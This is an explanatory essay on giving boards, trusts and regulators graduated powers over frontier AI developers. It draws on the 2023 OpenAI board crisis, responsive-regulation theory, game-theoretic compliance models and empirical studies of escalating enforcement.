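# Graduated intervention powers for bodies that oversee frontier AI developers

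## What are graduated powers, and why have overseers lacked them?

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. An oversight body is any person or institution with some authority over such a company, whether a board of directors, a committee of the board, a trust, a regulator or a law officer.

Graduated powers are a set of interventions, ranging from mild to severe, that let an oversight body match its response to the seriousness of a problem. The mildest is advice, and the most severe are dismissing the leadership and closing the business. Intermediate powers fall between these and include sending in outside inspectors, delaying a release, and limiting internal use, which is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, including before release. Bank and nuclear supervisors have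 had graduated powers for decades, but overseers of AI developers have mostly lacked them.

### Who oversees a frontier developer

Oversight bodies differ in where their authority comes from and in whether they can act on people, the company as a whole, or a particular model or release.

| Oversight body | Source of authority | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Company board | Corporate law and the company's charter | People first, since it appoints and dismisses the chief executive; in principle any company decision |
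| Board safety committee | Powers that the board delegates | A model or release, if the board has granted that power |
| Trust that elects directors | The company's charter | People, at one remove: the trust picks directors, who pick the chief executive |
| Regulator | Statute | The company, through orders and fines; a model where the statute allows it |
| Attorney general | Law enforcement and, in US states, supervision of charities | The company, through investigation, lawsuit or settlement |
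| Court | A case that somebody brings | People, company or model, within the law and the remedy the plaintiff asks for |

OpenAI's current safety committee can hold back a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects directors. These are existing examples of the second and third rows.

A board has the widest formal authority, but its job is usually described as overseeing the chief executive. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described it that way in 2026 as a paid expert witness for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. According to Piedmont Exedra, he told the jury that a nonprofit's board oversees the people who manage the organisation, and that above all it selects the chief executive, evaluates that person's work and discharges one who is not advancing the mission. That description includes little between evaluation and dismissal.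 The law does not forbid a board to order a measure narrower than dismissal, but part-time directors rarely have a procedure ready for it.

Courts have broader powers than boards, but they are slow. Elon Musk's lawsuit sought the removal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and money for the company's charitable arm (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), two and a half years after OpenAI's own board had tried to remove Altman. When delay is dangerous, a court or regulator may be able to issue a provisional order, a temporary restriction that takes effect before the full case for it has been heard.

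### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 is the standard example of an AI overseer using an extreme power. OpenAI was then a nonprofit whose board controlled a fast-growing commercial arm, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it (Fortune, 2024). On 17 November four directors dismissed Altman and removed both him and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. They said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. On 21 November the board decided to reinstate him as chief executive.

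Toner described what the directors knew in an interview on The TED AI Show, *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). They had learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter. Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Several times he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked. After Toner co-wrote a paper that displeased him, she said, he lied to other directors to push her off the board. Altman could offer an innocent explanation for any single incident, but the directors acted because the incidents had accumulated.

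Complaints from inside the company settled the matter. In October 2023 two executives told the directors about their experiences with Altman and sent supporting screenshots. Sutskever wrote the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying", and he testified in 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer in 2023, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board, according to Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (2026). Altman disputed this portrayal at the trial and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

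OpenAI's published summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. The firm, which conducted the review for a committee of the successor board, found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not driven the decision. It concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Many people had assumed that an alarming technical advance prompted the dismissal. Toner later called the best-known version of that story, about a breakthrough named Q*, "totally false" in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

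So the directors could have taken a less drastic step, and there is little evidence that they tried. Toner said only that they had been working on better structures and processes at board level. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. The old board could also have ordered what its successors did. The new board took three weeks to hire outside investigators, who went through more than 30,000 documents. When the review ended in March 2024, the new board announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and additional committees.

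Toner argues that a milder step would have warned Altman. She said the directors were sure that as soon as he suspected a move against him, he would do everything in his power to undermine the board before it could dismiss him, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. If she was right, the directors might have lost their seats before an open inquiry was finished. But the public evidence does not show whether she was right, and if she was wrong, secrecy deprived them of the one thing that might have persuaded the staff to support them, a documented case that Altman had been given a chance to answer. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company, so they did misjudge its consequences.

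Altman's dismissal destabilised the company over a weekend. The board named Murati interim chief executive, then replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch, when she tried to bring Altman back. Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman, according to Good Morning America. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow them, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that investors, led by Microsoft, pressed for a new board and Altman's return.

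The employees had mixed reasons for signing. According to Toner, people inside the company heard that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed. Some stood to make a lot of money from an upcoming sale of employee shares, some cared about their teams, and some feared retaliation if Altman returned and they had not supported him. Rosie Campbell, one of the safety staff who signed, told the jury she did so because she feared that OpenAI's employees would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care less about safety, according to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms.

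The same fear split the board. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. CTech reported that he told the court he had expected the company to collapse otherwise. Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart. Toner maintains that there were more than two options, and points out that the eventual settlement matched neither of the two that staff had heard about. The settlement still left Altman in charge, and only D'Angelo, of the four directors, kept a seat on the board. Toner also said that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her during those days (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

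### Why an extreme power goes unused

The directors lost control of the company by using the strongest power they had over it. A rough calculation shows why overseers in that position will usually do nothing. Suppose an oversight body thinks there is a probability *p* of a serious loss *L* if it leaves matters alone. A measure costs *C* to use and would avert a share *s* of the loss, after allowing for the chance that the measure does not hold. Using it is worthwhile only if

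*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*s* × *L*).

Suppose dismissing the chief executive would do harm equal to 40% of *L*, because staff may leave and the company may collapse, and would avert half the loss. The overseer should then wait until it is more than 80% sure of disaster. Delaying one release by a month might do harm equal to 2% of *L* and avert a fifth of the loss, which makes it worth doing once the probability of disaster reaches 10%. An overseer that can only dismiss the chief executive has no useful response between 10% and 80%. These figures are invented, but there is a similar gap whenever the extreme measure does a lot of harm relative to the harm it prevents.

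Executives can make the same calculation. If they know that their board will not act unless it is nearly certain, they can keep it uninformed or skip a review at little risk to themselves. A power is credible when the developer expects the overseer to be able and willing to use it. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to act and were willing to use it for one weekend, but they could not make their decision last. After November 2023, the executives of every other frontier developer had seen that the directors could not do so.

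Even a board that used a smaller power, such as blocking a very profitable release, might well receive a similar letter from staff and similar calls from investors. It seems more likely to survive that pressure, because a delay threatens fewer people's jobs and shares than the apparent end of the company does. This is a guess, though, and the OpenAI case cannot confirm it.

Some observers concluded that company boards were the wrong bodies to oversee AI developers. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argued that it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug" once an AI system had become uncontrollable, and that only governments could manage catastrophic risk, as Board Agenda reported. Drawing on their experience on OpenAI's board, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance like OpenAI's "will not suffice", as quoted in Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI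 Board Members*. In November 2023, though, the directors had almost no regulator to turn to. IMD's *OpenAI* (2023), a commentary by two business-school professors, noted that week that Britain had ruled out regulating AI in the short term and that France, Germany and Italy were holding up the EU's AI bill.

Moving authority to government does not change the calculation above either. A regulator whose only sanction is to shut a company down will find reasons to wait, much as a board does.

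### The parts of a graduated system

Most of the ideas for giving overseers graduated powers come from two lines of research. One is on the enforcement pyramid, a model in which regulators start with persuasion and escalate when it fails. The other is on graduated sanctions, which are penalties that start low and rise as breaches become more serious or are repeated. A system based on either needs the same components.

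An overseer needs a set of steps, each more severe than the last. A board might start by demanding written answers by a fixed date, then appoint an outside reviewer with access to staff and documents, require its own approval for each release, suspend one model's release or internal use, and transfer safety decisions away from a particular executive.

Graduated powers need triggers, which are facts or findings that permit or require an overseer to move to another step. A trigger that requires action spares the overseer the awkwardness of choosing to escalate, while one that only permits action leaves the overseer free to wait. Some triggers concern technology, such as a capability threshold, which is a level of model ability that a developer's safety framework ties to stronger safeguards. Others concern behaviour. If OpenAI's board had adopted a rule that any major launch without notice to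 directors would bring in an outside reviewer, the launch of ChatGPT would have triggered a review a year before the dismissal, based on a single undisputed fact. The directors instead had to act on what Toner called at the trial "a pattern of behavior", which is much harder to show to 770 employees.

Overseers also need a way to verify compliance that does not depend on the people they oversee. Toner described the chief executive as the board's main source of information about the company, and McCauley testified that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. A board in that position can give an order without knowing whether it was carried out. An auditor who reports directly to the directors, or a protected channel for staff, would give the board some of the independent information it lacks.

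When an overseer imposes a restriction, it should also state what will end it, such as two clean audits or a repaired safeguard. This step is easy to overlook, but without it the developer has little to gain by complying, and the overseer hesitates to impose a measure that might never be lifted.

Last, the system keeps a final sanction, usually dismissal or closure. The lower steps depend on it, because a developer would probably ignore a suspension if doing so had no further consequence.

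Overseers can have two different grounds for escalating. The first is the developer's conduct. Conduct-based escalation is a response to a developer that broke a rule, concealed something or refused to cooperate. A disputed episode at OpenAI illustrates this. Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer, asked to assume that this was true, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. A fitting step would be to require independent confirmation of every later review until the company had a record of honest reporting.

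Now suppose the company had carried out every review and promptly reported the results, which showed that the model could guide a novice through an attack on a hospital's network. Nobody has done anything wrong, so there is no one to fine or discipline, but the release still has to wait for better safeguards. Hazard-based escalation means moving to stronger powers because the danger has grown, whether or not the developer is at fault, and it ends when the danger is under control. By Toner's and WilmerHale's accounts, the 2023 dismissal was entirely conduct-based. A developer that hides a dangerous test result gives its overseers both grounds for escalation, and they may then have good reason to start above the lowest step.

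## How does the enforcement pyramid work?

Under the enforcement pyramid, a regulator first tries to persuade a firm to obey the law, turns to harsher measures if the firm refuses, and relents when the firm reforms. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposed it as a way to resolve an old dispute between people who thought companies obey only under threat and people who thought persuasion was enough.

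John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, had interviewed managers and watched inspections in coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found support for both views. Nursing homes often agreed to expensive improvements where inspectors never prosecuted anybody. When he asked why, managers said it was the law or it was best for the residents. Other managers took advantage of any leniency, and the same person might do either, depending on the day and how the inspector behaved.

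It is risky for a regulator to sort firms into good and bad in advance. Threatening every firm antagonises managers who would have complied anyway, and they start looking for loopholes. If the regulator only persuades, firms that care solely about profit will cheat. Persuading first and punishing later works tolerably well with both kinds of firm, so the regulator does not need to know beforehand which kind it is dealing with.

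### The steps

Ayres and Braithwaite give an example with six steps:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. civil fines
4. criminal prosecution
5. a plant shutdown or a temporary suspension of the firm's licence
6. permanent revocation of the licence

The width of each layer shows how often the regulator uses that step. Most cases end at the base, and very few reach the tip. The two authors thought these particular steps might suit workplace safety, pollution or nursing homes but would not suit banking. They cared more about having an ordered range of steps than about exactly which steps it included.

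Different steps address different reasons firms break the rules. Persuasion appeals to managers' sense of responsibility, while fines and prosecution appeal to their self-interest. Suspension and revocation stop the activity itself, which matters when a firm is too stubborn to respond to incentives or stands to gain more from an offence than any fine could take away.

Intermediate steps help a regulator avoid the problem OpenAI's directors faced when their only sanction was a drastic one. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of a broadcasting regulator whose sole sanction is to take a station off the air, which the public will accept only after an extraordinary offence. Intermediate steps also make stalling more expensive. A firm that negotiates for a year before complying saves a year of compliance costs, unless penalties and inspections increase in the meantime.

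Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. The government begins by letting an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it moves to enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and the state ratifies them and steps in when the firm fails to enforce them. The next level is ordinary regulation with punishment at the regulator's discretion, and the top level is regulation with automatic punishment. A law that made frontier developers write safety frameworks, submit them for approval and pay penalties for ignoring them would be enforced self-regulation. Because one firm's misconduct may bring stricter rules on the whole industry, an industry association has a reason to discipline its members.

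### The severe final sanction

Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with a more severe final sanction will need to punish less. They call such a regulator a "benign big gun". If a firm believes it will eventually lose its licence if it keeps resisting, it has good reason to settle while the regulator is still only talking.

Their evidence for this is suggestive at most. Braithwaite and a colleague, Peter Grabosky, had studied 96 Australian regulators and found a group that hardly ever used its enormous powers. The central bank could take over other banks, and the broadcasting tribunal could revoke licences, but both relied mainly on hints. The study could not measure whether these agencies achieved their goals, so they may have held back because firms respected them or because they were timid.

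The claim also has two conditions. One is that the sanction must be credible, because a firm will ignore a penalty that politicians would never allow. Closing a frontier developer that other companies and government departments rely on may well be such a penalty.

The other condition is that the regulator should keep the threat in the background. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine a taxpayer who has misread a rule. He fights if the auditor treats him as a cheat and threatens him, but is more likely to apologise and pay if the auditor assumes he made an honest mistake. They cite experiments in which conspicuous rewards and punishments weakened the desire of children and students to behave well for its own sake. Companies may not respond as students do, but the nursing-home managers Braithwaite studied did complain about inspectors who assumed the worst.

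### The repeated game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984), the political scientist John Scholz explained, without appealing to conscience, why a firm that cares only about profit would cooperate with a lenient regulator. He treated regulation as a game that the firm and the regulator play repeatedly.

A regulator and a firm can both gain from cooperating. One Californian manufacturer saved millions of dollars by convincing the local air-pollution agency that a thicker oil would cut its emissions by more than the scrubber the law required. But a firm can cheat by exaggerating what its cheaper method achieves, and an agency can cheat by accepting the cheaper method and then demanding the scrubber as well. This makes their situation a prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat,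 both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Repetition can solve it. Suppose that a firm's payoff in each round is as follows.

| | Regulator cooperates | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3 | 0 |
| Firm evades | 4 | 1 |

Let *w* be the weight that the firm gives to the next round compared with this one, and suppose that the regulator answers any evasion with permanent conflict. A firm that always complies can expect

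3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3 / (1 − *w*).

A firm that evades gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, or

4 + *w* + *w*² + … = 4 + *w* / (1 − *w*).

Complying is at least as good for the firm when 3 ≥ 4(1 − *w*) + *w*, which simplifies to *w* ≥ (4 − 3) / (4 − 1) = 1/3. If the firm weights the next round at *w* = 1/2, it gets 6 by complying and 5 by evading. At *w* = 1/5, it gets 3.75 by complying and 4.25 by evading, so it evades.

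Permanent conflict is a poor policy in practice, because a firm that the regulator will never forgive has no reason to reform. Scholz recommends tit for tat instead. The regulator cooperates at first, then punishes a firm that evaded in the last round and cooperates with one that complied. With the payoffs in the table, the threshold under tit for tat is still one third, so the regulator can forgive firms without weakening deterrence.

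The weight *w* depends on how heavily the firm discounts later income and how likely it thinks another round is. Scholz used the cost of capital at the time to estimate a discount factor of about 0.8 a year for an average industrial firm. A firm that expected to deal with its regulator indefinitely would therefore easily exceed the threshold.

Scholz also worked out which penalties help. In a hypothetical case, a firm needed a *w* of 0.67 to cooperate when there were no penalties. He then added an expected penalty of $1,000, with $150 off for a firm that complied and $450 off when the regulator was enforcing cooperatively. The threshold fell to 0.24. The discounts caused the entire drop, and raising the basic $1,000 would have changed nothing, because every firm faced it. This qualifies the claim about severe final sanctions, since a heavier maximum penalty encourages compliance only to the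 extent that compliant firms can expect to escape it.

The regulator has to cooperate too. If it responds to cooperation by demanding more, like the agency that accepts the cheaper method and then insists on the scrubber, firms learn to cooperate less. This makes it harder to combine conduct-based with hazard-based escalation. Suppose a developer honestly reports that its model has a dangerous capability, and its overseer delays the release. Even if the delay isn't meant as a punishment, the developer loses as much revenue as if it were. Unless concealment would cost more, the next developer has a reason to hide what it finds.

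### When one release decides the future

The result changes when a developer believes that a single release will decide its future, because it then has less reason to care about the regulator's response in the next round. It may expect to become too powerful to regulate if it wins, or to go bankrupt if it loses. If it sees only a one-in-four chance that the regulator will still matter to it afterwards, and applies a discount factor of 0.8 to later income, then *w* is 0.2. This is below one third, so the developer evades. If it is sure that this is the last round, *w* is zero, and promises or threats about later rounds have no effect.

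A large enough gain from evasion has the same effect even when the relationship continues. Suppose that evading a cooperative regulator brings 11 instead of 4. Tit for tat then fails at any value of *w*, because a firm that alternates between evading and complying averages 5.5 a round (11, then 0), against 3 for steady compliance. The threat of permanent conflict can still work, but the minimum *w* it requires rises to (11 − 3) / (11 − 1) = 0.8. By Scholz's estimate, an average company would be right at that threshold, and any larger gain would lead it to evade.

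Slow detection makes the problem worse because a firm gives less weight to a later response. Scholz represented uncertainty about compliance as a longer round, since the regulator cannot respond until it knows what the firm did. With a discount factor of 0.8 a year, a firm gives a response five years away a weight of about 0.33, just under the threshold in the original example.

Penalties within the same round can still work in principle. If a developer gains 8 by evading and the regulator catches half of all evasions, the fine has to exceed 16, which is more than five rounds of normal earnings. Many companies could not pay that, and it would not deter one that expects to go bankrupt without the release. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a profit-maximising firm that the regulator meets only once, and that some offences are too lucrative to deter. In those cases they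 recommend incapacitation, which here would mean a power to hold back the release.

Frontier developers release models often enough that the ordinary repeated game may describe most of their dealings with an overseer. The exception, a release that a developer thinks will decide its future, is likely to matter most because an overseer would probably want to examine it closely.

### Guarding against capture

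The conditions that help a regulator and a firm trust each other also help the firm capture the regulator, so that it serves the firm's interests instead of the public's. In the Australian study, agencies prosecuted less when they supervised few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited inspectors from the industry. An AI regulator would probably fit most of that description, since there are few frontier developers and they employ many of the experts. The usual remedy is to rotate staff, but rotation also breaks up the long relationships that cooperation depends on.

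Ayres and Braithwaite propose tripartism, which adds a public-interest group as a third party alongside the regulator and the firm. The group sees all the information the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the firm, and can sue or prosecute under the same law as the regulator. In workplace safety, the simplest case, an elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, receives the report and can take enforcement action if the inspector does not. Most Australian states had recently moved towards such a system when their book appeared.

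A third player makes capture more expensive. If each of *N* groups costs as much to win over as the regulator does, the firm must pay *N* + 1 times as much for the same benefit. A group's members can also vote out a leader who has sold out, or leave and found a rival group. On this account, lobbying that stops a regulator from harassing a compliant firm can leave everyone better off, and the danger is lobbying that makes the regulator tolerate evasion.

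One objection is that campaigners will punish firms that have done nothing wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups chase symbolic victories when they have no chance of real ones, and that groups without information cannot tell compliant firms from evasive ones. They admit that their case is "purely theoretical", and the evidence they cite is slight and unfavourable. A study by Scholz of 34 American states found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where labour was more involved. But Scholz measured involvement by the number of complaints workers filed, and poor enforcement may have caused the complaints.

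The third player's right to see everything the regulator sees is the hardest part of tripartism to copy for frontier AI. The regulator's files might include ways to misuse a model or to steal it, so the third player would need security vetting, and a vetted group is less independent of the government that vets it. Tripartism also cannot replace legal limits on the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite want firms to be able to appeal to independent courts, and they want the state to set a maximum penalty and specify which offences can carry it.

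### Moving down and rewarding good conduct

The 1992 book describes moving down the pyramid as well as up. Once a firm has put reforms in place, the regulator should treat it as responsible again. Punishment can encourage reform if a short, painful period is followed by a longer one of restored trust, and if the firm can shorten the painful period by cooperating. The American securities regulator, for example, persuaded the oil company Gulf and the brokerage E. F. Hutton to pay for independent lawyers, who reported publicly on the companies' misconduct and on which senior managers should leave. An AI overseer could do the same at little cost to itself.

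Braithwaite restated the theory in a 2011 article, *The essence of responsive regulation*, and put more weight on how regulators talk to firms. According to a post by IIRP, a restorative justice institute, that relies heavily on the article, the regulator asks open questions, listens, and helps the other side find its own reasons to change. It avoids combative arguments with people who resist, but makes clear that it will stay with the problem until someone solves it.

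Braithwaite later paired the pyramid of sanctions with a pyramid of supports, in which a firm receives more recognition and help as it improves (*Responsive regulation*, John Braithwaite's website). A regulator without enough power of its own can use what he calls networked escalation, bringing in more partners at each step. *When to Punish, When to Persuade and When to Reward*, a later article by another scholar, redesigns the pyramid as a "regulatory diamond" that combines enforcement of the law with encouragement to exceed it.

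Rewards fit Scholz's arithmetic because anything that makes compliance more valuable lowers the threshold for cooperation. For instance, a developer with a record of accurate reporting might get faster reviews. But the overseer should not relax its checks on dangerous capabilities as a reward, because an honest developer's model can be as dangerous as a dishonest one's.

### Objections

In *Really responsive regulation* (2008), the legal scholars Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argue that the pyramid improved on older approaches but does not cover enough of what regulators have to do. They point out that competition and the habits of an industry often influence a firm more than its regulator does, in which case working up the pyramid one step at a time wastes effort. If a regulator can easily find out that certain firms ignore advice, it should start higher with them, and it may also have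 to start higher when the possible harm is catastrophic.

Ayres and Braithwaite anticipated part of this objection. They argued that regulators often misjudge firms, and that a firm has little reason to prove its regulator wrong once the regulator has given up on it. This is a good reply for an inspectorate that oversees thousands of nursing homes, but it is weaker for frontier AI, where an overseer has only a handful of companies to study and they compete intensely.

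Baldwin and Black also doubt that regulators can move down the pyramid as easily as up, because punishment damages the relationship that persuasion needs. Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge this difficulty. Stating in advance what will end a restriction should make moving down easier, since the firm can then get the restriction lifted by meeting those conditions, without winning back anyone's goodwill.

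A regulator cannot take even the first step up the pyramid against a breach it does not know about. Baldwin and Black studied enforcement by a British government department whose work included sea fishing. Boats landed their catches at many sites, inspectors saw only a small share of them, and the quota system relied on crews to report their own catches. Under-reporting was extensive, and nobody could say how many offences went undetected. An overseer that relied on a developer's own account of its safety tests would have a similar problem.

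Baldwin and Black want regulators to respond to a firm's compliance record and also to consider how the firm thinks, the institutions around the regulator, how different enforcement tools work, whether the regulation is achieving its aims, and changes in any of these. This is sensible advice, though they acknowledge that it may require more analysis than a regulator has the time and money to do.

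In *Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?*, Mascini (2013) argues that practitioners liked the pyramid because it justified the professional freedom they wanted, and scholars liked it because it offered a practical improvement without a political argument about how to regulate capitalism. Both groups largely neglected the questions about power and the public interest that were central for Ayres and Braithwaite.

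This criticism applies more to the readers than to Ayres and Braithwaite, who devoted a long chapter to tripartism. But they described their proposal as a method of regulation, not a choice of ends, and were pleased that people of very different politics could support it. An AI regulator could operate the pyramid perfectly and still enforce a rule that permits too much risk.

The British criminologists Steve Tombs and David Whyte make the most damaging political objection. Their paper *Transcending the deregulation debate?* (2013) studied workplace safety in Britain, mainly between 2000 and 2010. It argues that responsive regulation allowed deregulation to gather pace when officials combined it with a policy of concentrating enforcement on the highest risks. Their earlier *A deadly consensus* (2010) argued that the enforcement styles academics recommended were easy to degrade because they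 suited the economic policy of the day. The Open University's *Social murder* reports that inspections by the national safety regulator fell by 60% between 2003/04 and 2013/14. Between 2003/04 and 2014/15, the regulator's prosecutions fell by 35% and preventive inspections by local authorities fell by 96%.

These figures do not show that the pyramid caused the decline, and in one respect Britain did the opposite of what Ayres and Braithwaite advised. They wanted regulators to use the money saved on litigation to inspect more firms, and they warned that persuasion would stop working if a government removed the top of the pyramid. Tombs and Whyte are still right that the policy can be imitated cheaply. A regulator that persuades because firms fear its powers and one that persuades because it can afford nothing else may both report very few prosecutions. Inspection figures are a better way to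 tell them apart, because even a regulator that firms fear has to keep checking that they comply.

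## Does escalating enforcement improve compliance?

Researchers have tested parts of the enforcement pyramid much more often than the whole. The best studies suggest that firms comply more when penalties rise for those that don't fix a problem, and that inspections prevent some harm on their own. There is much less evidence that a regulator does better by starting with persuasion and escalating only when persuasion fails.

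### Firms' accounts of a competition regulator

The most direct test of the whole theory comes from Australia. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, Nielsen and Parker (2009) asked businesses how the national competition regulator had behaved during an investigation and how they themselves had responded. The survey covered 999 large businesses between mid-2004 and mid-2005, according to Parker and Nielsen's *The Fels Effect*. The test uses fewer of them, because only businesses that had been investigated could answer these questions.

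Nielsen and Parker measured tit for tat separately from restorative treatment, in which the regulator shows the firm respect, listens to its side and concentrates on repairing the harm. They found little evidence that the regulator practised tit for tat. Where it did, they found a little evidence that firms behaved better, but their attitudes did not improve. For restorative treatment, they found clearer evidence of better attitudes but none of better behaviour.

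These results support tit for tat only weakly, but they aren't strong evidence against it. If few firms experienced it, even a large effect would have been hard to detect. The results also depend on what firms perceived, and a firm that has just lost a case is likely to be biased. *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), a review of the evidence on the blog Regulatory Frontlines, warns that firms tend to see regulators as harsher than the regulators intend, and that firms that know little about the rules may experience escalation as bullying.

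### Rising penalties for polluters

Air-pollution enforcement in the United States is easier to study because regulators escalate by giving a plant a formal status. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts label repeat or serious offenders "high priority violators". A plant with this label faces more inspections and larger fines until it fixes the problem.

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimates how much this escalation achieves. The 2018 working paper gives the example of a Texas oil refinery. In 2011 a valve that should have been open was closed, and a pipeline leaked benzene and other chemicals. The refinery became a high priority violator, so when it had another minor release in 2012, regulators doubled the fine. The extra scrutiny continued through several more releases until the refinery made two investments in pollution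 control. Regulators removed its high priority violator status in 2013.

The three economists had quarterly records for nearly every plant in the most polluting industries from 2007 to 2013, more than 2.3 million observations. They used the records to calculate how often regulators inspect, fine and reclassify plants in different situations. They then modelled a plant that decides each quarter whether to invest in pollution control, weighing the cost of investing against the fines and scrutiny it can expect if it doesn't.

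The economists used the plants' actual decisions to estimate how bad each outcome was for them. In the simplest version of the model, the label alone is as bad for an average plant as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, and a new investment is as bad as a fine of $480,000. The economists then changed the penalties in the model and calculated how the plants would respond.

Blundell and colleagues estimate that pollution damage would rise by 164% if regulators charged all violators the same fine, whatever their status, and collected the same total in fines as they do now. They also estimate that keeping damage at its current level without escalation would require regulators to collect 519% more in fines. In their working paper, they put the increase in damage at 167% and estimated that nearly 23 times as many plants would be high priority violators and that regulators would need 120% more inspections.

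A hypothetical plant with a fault that would cost $90,000 to repair shows why escalation makes such a difference. The regulator fines the plant when the fault is found, and again in each of the next four quarters if the fault remains.

| | Flat fines | Escalating fines |
|---|---|---|
| First fine | $25,000 | $5,000 |
| Each of the four later fines | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Fines the plant avoids by repairing | $100,000 | $100,000 |
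| Fines paid by a plant that repairs at once | $25,000 | $5,000 |

The plant repairs the fault under either system, because repair costs less than the later fines. But a plant that responds well pays five times as much in fines under the flat system. If the regulator cut the flat fine to $5,000, repairing the fault would save the plant only $20,000 in later fines, which is less than the cost of the repair, so the plant would leave the fault alone. Scholz's discounts for compliant firms worked in the same way.

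The working paper also found that steeper escalation than the EPA already used would have only a small effect. An overseer designing a set of steps should therefore worry more about whether penalties rise at all when a problem goes unrepaired than about how fast they rise.

The main weakness is that these results come from simulations. The economists observed plants under the existing system and had to infer how the plants would behave without it. They also treated each alternative set of penalties as fixed, without modelling how the EPA might react if pollution soared. The EPA's system is also not a full pyramid, because the agency can fine a plant without trying persuasion first. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* (2020) cautions that not every form of escalation counts as responsive regulation. The study is good evidence for graduated penalties, but it does not test whether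 regulators should start with persuasion.

A regulator can also escalate across a whole company. Texas scores each plant on its own environmental record and each owner on the record of all its plants, and uses both scores to decide where to send inspectors. In *Dynamic Regulation with Firm Linkages*, Leisten and Vreugdenhil (2026) studied 7,379 of these plants from 2012 to 2020. They simulated a larger budget that would raise a plant's chance of inspection by ten percentage points on average, and compared ways of spending it.

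Sending the extra inspectors to plants with bad records lowered the social cost of pollution at multi-plant firms by 55.3%, compared with ignoring plants' records. Sending them to plants whose owners had bad records lowered it by 76.2%. Deterrence accounted for 67.5 percentage points of the second reduction, because owners knew that a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to their others. The remaining 8.7 points came from better information, since a violation at one plant suggests violations elsewhere in the firm.

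This too is a simulation, and its measure of social cost is based on the regulator's priorities, inferred from where it sends inspectors. The results were similar when Leisten and Vreugdenhil used more direct measures of pollution. They note that deterrence depends partly on the regulator's ability to commit to a policy, so an owner who expected to negotiate an exception would be less deterred.

### Inspection and publicity as separate steps

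Inspection is a low step on most enforcement pyramids and the one researchers have tested most rigorously. California's workplace safety regulator chose some inspections at random, which removes the usual concern that inspected firms differ from the rest. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales or firms' survival.

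A larger national study suggests that the effect is real but may be smaller. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used a lottery to choose which workplaces with very high injury rates to inspect, and 13,251 workplaces entered the study. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a review by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, reports that an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or about 0.8 injuries over four years. That estimate came from the analysis planned in advance and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.07). The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), puts the reduction at 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

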